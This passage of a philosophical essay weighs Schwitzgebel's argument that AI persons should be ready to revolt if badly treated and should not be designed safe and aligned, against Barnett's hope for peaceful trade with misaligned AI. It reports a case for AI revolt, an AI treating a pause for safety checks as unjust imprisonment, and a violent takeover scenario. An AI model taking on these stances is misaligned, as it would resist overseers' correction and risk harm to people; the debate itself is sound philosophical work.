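Schwitzgebel's conclusion would make some violence more likely, since he thinks AI persons should be ready to revolt if people treat them badly enough. Decent treatment would remove the justification for a revolt, but an AI might still consider itself oppressed, for instance if it regarded a pause for safety checks as unjust imprisonment. People can avoid both problems by not creating AI persons. Schwitzgebel recommends against designing an AI to be safe and aligned unless we know it lacks humanlike moral standing, but he doubts anyone will find a reliable way to tell within twenty years.

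By his definitions, engineered humans and faithful, free emulations would be neither safe nor aligned. They would put their own interests first at least sometimes, and they might fight if others enslaved them. Anyone who expects peace with them must therefore think peace doesn't require complete loyalty to human interests. That supports Barnett's hope for trade with misaligned AI, but only if whatever restrains engineered humans and emulations would also restrain AI.

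Schwitzgebel allows an exception if creating a safe and aligned AI person is the only way to save humanity. Someone who expects a violent takeover by default, and sees no way to stop others from building dangerous AI, could accept his principle and think the exception applies. Someone who shares Barnett's optimism would find the exception much harder to justify.
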